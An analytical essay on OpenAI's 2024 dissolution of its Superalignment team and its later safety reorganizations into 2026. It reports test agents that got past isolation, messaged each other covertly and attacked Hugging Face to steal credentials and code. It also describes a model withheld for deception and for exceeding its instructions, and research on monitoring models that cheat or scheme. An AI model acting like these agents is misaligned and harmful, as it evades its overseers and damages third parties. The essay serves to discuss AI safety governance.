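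Gwern did not expect the damage to show quickly. He thought OpenAI could keep enlarging its models and reporting higher revenue for years before it missed the next important idea. GPT-5 was presumably settled before the board fight, in his view, but he wondered whether the company had enough ideas for a GPT-6. He thought that either the departures did not matter much and OpenAI would continue to outpace everyone, or the company was already dead, like a victim of radiation poisoning, and nobody had noticed yet. He saw few possibilities in between.

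By 2026 the outcome looked more like something in between. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), the board's manager named five models whose abilities had grown faster than expected. Four were Anthropic's, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

One person's list is weak evidence, but it fits neither of Gwern's scenarios well. OpenAI could still surprise someone who follows AI closely, so its research had not stopped, but it was not outpacing everyone else either.

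Leike and several of his former colleagues went to Anthropic, as Gwern would have predicted. Their move doesn't prove that OpenAI lost its lead because they left, since Anthropic was already a strong competitor with many safety researchers of its own. Gwern's idea that safety research can improve products has better support, since RLHF came out of safety research and improved ChatGPT.

### Whether 80,000 Hours should list OpenAI jobs

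The resignations left effective altruists debating whether people concerned about safety should work at OpenAI. For years 80,000 Hours had directed people toward AI companies, and as late as February 2024 it wrote that for some readers even a job outside safety at one of them could be the best career step. On the EA Forum, one member argued that if OpenAI had gone badly wrong, it needed more safety-conscious employees. Another replied that the people who quit had surely considered this, which made their decision even more alarming.

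In July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the careers group should stop sending OpenAI free talent. His reasons included the broken compute pledge and the exit agreements. He accepted that some people might do good there, but only if they had the skill and inside knowledge to keep their judgment in a culture that worked against them, and he said a job board couldn't select for those qualities. He wanted OpenAI to have a way to regain good standing, but he said a new team like Superalignment would not be enough, because the company could do the minimum needed to look good.

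Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritize existential safety. He had already limited OpenAI's listings on the board to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world was better off if it succeeded. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them "lack political power and … play second fiddle to capabilities work".

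Much of their disagreement was about whether to believe OpenAI's job advertisements. Raemon asked how Barnes would recognize a job that OpenAI had merely labeled "alignment". Raemon picked an Alignment Science position from the job board and estimated a 60% chance that it was really capabilities work. Barnes did not expect the team descriptions to be outright lies. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goals to emphasize safety less. That standard is better than Raemon's guess because anyone can check it, but an applicant who took the wrong job might work there for a year before finding out.

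A commenter named Elizabeth asked why 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicized AI company, so anyone who learned of its jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to contribute much to safety. She thought the listing could still sway someone who was hesitating, but mainly by implying that 80,000 Hours approved. Barnes said the job board did not endorse employers. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would take a listing as an endorsement anyway and suggested a separate section for employers the group was happy to endorse. He would have changed his mind if a survey had found that fewer than 10% of users saw it that way. Oliver Habryka liked the idea of separate sections but wanted blunter warnings, and drafted one that compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does.

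Raemon's post scored 266 and Barnes's first reply 97, so both appealed to forum readers, but the scores don't measure what AI safety researchers in general believed. Within two days Barnes had reworded the disclaimer on the listings, which Raemon called an improvement but still "pretty insufficient". The debate changed little else, since Barnes had narrowed the listings before it began. OpenAI was still on the job board in August 2026, a month after 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change so that it could concentrate on AI.

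## The defense that the work was reorganized, and how it has fared

OpenAI told its critics that the Superalignment team's work would continue in its other research teams. The company told Axios that this change had begun "weeks ago". Schulman, who replaced Leike, had no dedicated team to run.

If OpenAI's dates are right, it began breaking up the team while Sutskever and Leike were still its official heads, so their resignations were not the only reason for the breakup. The early start could be part of why Leike resigned, though his posts don't mention it.

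### What Altman and Brockman wrote

Altman and Brockman began their joint statement of 18 May by saying that OpenAI had warned the world about AGI, called for international governance and worked to make GPT-4 safe to release. It had also adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. They expected future AI systems to act on their users' behalf and wrote that making these systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work". The hard problems they listed included scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people find difficult to check. The Superalignment team had been working on that problem, but Altman and Brockman didn't mention the team, its compute or who would do the research now.

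Zvi replied that he saw no new information in the statement and no answer to the concerns people had raised. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called it "lengthy but ultimately vague". Timothy Lee, a journalist who doesn't worry about existential risk from AI, had more specific questions, none of which the statement answers. He wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, or thought the team had the wrong approach or bad management, and whether the team's resources would go to some new effort.

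Altman and Brockman's statement contains one promise that outsiders could later check. They wrote that OpenAI was not sure when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

### Outsiders who approved

Some outsiders who defended the dissolution thought OpenAI had moved the work to a better place, while others thought it had cut the work and was right to do so.

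Aaron Holmes made the case for integration in The Information about two weeks after the resignations. Several AI safety experts, whom he did not name, had told him that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". He also thought critics had good reason to be skeptical, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Altman and three other directors, together half of OpenAI's board, were the only members of the new Safety and Security Committee.

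The argument is plausible, because alignment researchers need access to the newest models and have more influence on a model if they work with the people training it. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety or responsibility staff across the company, with the same justification. But the Superalignment team's main known conflict was over compute, and moving its members to other teams doesn't create more compute and may only make the conflict harder to see. OpenAI could have integrated the researchers and still kept a separate account of the compute it had promised them.

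Gallabytes, the commenter who was happy to see the resources go elsewhere, objected to the research itself. He called "superalignment" and "weak to strong generalization", the idea behind the team's experiments in using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, terrible ways of thinking about how to control neural networks. His argument justifies dissolving the team only if OpenAI spent the resources on better safety research. OpenAI has never published figures showing whether it did.

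LeCun and Colin Fraser, another skeptic, criticized the team and did not claim that its work would continue. LeCun thought OpenAI's more sensible employees had been right to marginalize it. In another post, which The Decoder quoted, he wrote that people who believe in an approaching evil can fall into a "spiral of purity", become toxic to the organization that pays them, and leave. Fraser thought a large division devoted to "science fiction larping", or live-action role-play, was bad for business. He thought it was useful to get a chatbot to behave as its maker wants, but not to prepare for superintelligence.

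Fraser also noticed that this put OpenAI in an awkward position, because its public message was that the science fiction scenario was real. He joked that the company needed a figurehead for superalignment who would not ask for a billion dollars. His joke is close to Ruthenis's charge of safety-washing on LessWrong, except that Fraser thought little would be lost if the charge was true.

Schulman, whom OpenAI had just put in charge of the work, disagreed with LeCun. The Decoder reported that he thought AGI was possible within two or three years. He said that if it arrived much sooner than expected, OpenAI might want to slow down training and deployment until it was confident it could handle AGI safely. These views make him an unlikely choice to succeed Leike if OpenAI cut the research because it had stopped believing in the danger.

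### Cats, printing presses and the summer of 2026

LeCun's argument depended on his forecast that AI would need years to become as smart as a cat and more years to become as smart as a person. He compared the Superalignment team to someone in 1925 urgently trying to control jet airliners. He also warned against mistaking a language model's ability to store and retrieve knowledge for intelligence.

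The comparison with a cat has held up poorly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Finding a flaw that nobody knew about takes more than retrieval. Someone who defines intelligence by how an animal gets around in the physical world might still rank the cat higher. But the Superalignment team was meant to study AI whose work people can't reliably supervise, and that problem arose before AI could match a cat in the physical world.

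By then OpenAI had already lost control of some of its models during testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, describes what happened. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. As early as May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents writing to each other on an improvised message board but had not understood what it meant. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

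The economist Tyler Cowen took a different position from LeCun in a Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*. He wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month "the AI safety movement died", and that the real work of making AI safer was only starting. He argued that nobody solved the safety problems of the printing press in advance, so companies should build AI systems, offer them to users and fix problems as they appear. The column doesn't mention the Superalignment team, so it shows the mood that month but doesn't judge the dissolution. Zvi's only reply, in *AI #65*, was that the timing of Cowen's claim could hardly have been worse.

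The Hugging Face attack shows both the value and the limits of Cowen's method. OpenAI learned from the failure and on 18 August announced new safeguards and a slower pace of training. But the models had not yet been released to the public, so user feedback could not have exposed the problem, and another company suffered the damage.

### The teams that closed after May 2024

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. This is the best testimony in the company's favor from anyone who held the job. But it comes from a departing cofounder, and Sutskever's farewell is a reason not to rely too much on such compliments. Whatever his reasons, Schulman left before he could have done much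 of the work OpenAI had named him to continue.

Several journalists have seen later team closures as a continuation of what happened to Superalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the Mission Alignment team, which it disbanded in February 2026. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, so its closure removed a source of internal advice but is little evidence of what happened to research on controlling AI.

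According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That purpose is much broader than Superalignment's, which was to find technical ways to control superhuman AI. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor", and Gizmodo writes that it seems to have been that, but the name probably misled them. The team had seven employees when it closed, compared with about 25 for Superalignment, and OpenAI moved all seven to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who led it, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

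The Preparedness team is a more serious case, because its job was to work out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

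The two accounts agree that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but differ over whether the result is still a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply meets that objection only if Jain has the time and staff to connect the work on those subjects.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI continued to do alignment research after it dissolved the team. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga, Leo Gao and colleagues published experiments in which GPT-4o detected a more capable model cheating on programming tasks by reading the other model's written reasoning. That September, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research published a method for training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals. The method made covert behavior much rarer in tests but did not eliminate it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for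 frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them.

The 2025 monitoring experiments are the best evidence for the reorganization account. The researchers studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a central question for the Superalignment team, and the stronger model in their experiments came after OpenAI had dissolved the team. Two of the researchers, Baker and Gao, had worked on the team's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, so at least some of the same people kept studying the same problem at OpenAI. This also suggests that OpenAI kept the way of thinking about control that Gallabytes hoped it would leave behind, although monitoring a model's reasoning is not the same as training it with a weak supervisor.

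Not For Private Gain notes OpenAI's admission that its monitors for written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", meaning the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Chen and others at OpenAI have argued that integration brings safety work closer to model development, but in this case OpenAI hadn't applied the monitoring research to some of its most dangerous tests, even though it had been public for more than a year. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed wider monitoring of written reasoning among the company's new safeguards.

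### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI repeated its 2024 argument on a larger scale. Zeff broke the news in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization meant to integrate safety with research. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

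Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also carried, he said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

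Chen's argument is more specific than the one OpenAI gave in 2024. A team involved from the start can change how the company trains a model, while a team that first sees it shortly before launch can do little except approve or delay it. But the faster schedule that makes early involvement useful also makes every objection more disruptive. Zeff reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the week the merger became public, although the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones.

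Most journalists interpreted the merger in light of the Superalignment team's dissolution in 2024. The Next Web said it looked familiar and quoted Leike's line about shiny products. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its generous explanation was that a young industry may still be learning where in the process safety checks belong. Its less generous one was that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to launch products faster, though it conceded that there was no direct evidence for this. A few weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models.

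The changes in 2024 and 2026 are less alike than these articles suggest. In 2024 OpenAI lost its head of alignment and dispersed the Superalignment team's researchers, whereas in 2026 it also put its head of alignment in charge of the safety teams, which could make alignment more influential. In both cases, though, people worried about safety ended up under executives who were also responsible for producing better models.

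### Whether integrated staff can delay a release

According to The Next Web, critics' main objection is that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Two months after the merger, on 28 September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

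This is the strongest evidence for integration. OpenAI withheld the model because of alignment failures, as Altman and Brockman had said in May 2024 it would be willing to do. The executive who explained the decision ran safety under the merged structure.

It is a limited test, however. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest largely coincided. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay was short, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers want but safety staff consider too dangerous. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether Jain could have stopped the launch if more senior executives had wanted to go ahead.

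Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. On paper, then, Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the advisory group in 2025, probably could not require safeguards that the leaders rejected. She left the company in July 2026.

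The committee is more independent than it was in May 2024, when Altman was one of its four members. Zico Kolter, who now chairs it, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not that of its for-profit company. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has any staff of its own.

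The best-documented power to delay a release therefore belongs to a body outside the research organization, which complicates both sides of the 2024 argument. Integrated staff may do good work but still need independent support in a dispute. But the Superalignment team had no authority over launches either, so keeping it would not have given OpenAI an independent check on releases.

Delaying releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity by the agents to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The worst of these decisions came before Chen's reorganization could have had much effect, so they aren't evidence against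 the merger, but they show that safety staff need the power to stop tests and training runs as well as launches. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must now pass one review before employees can use it and another before release.
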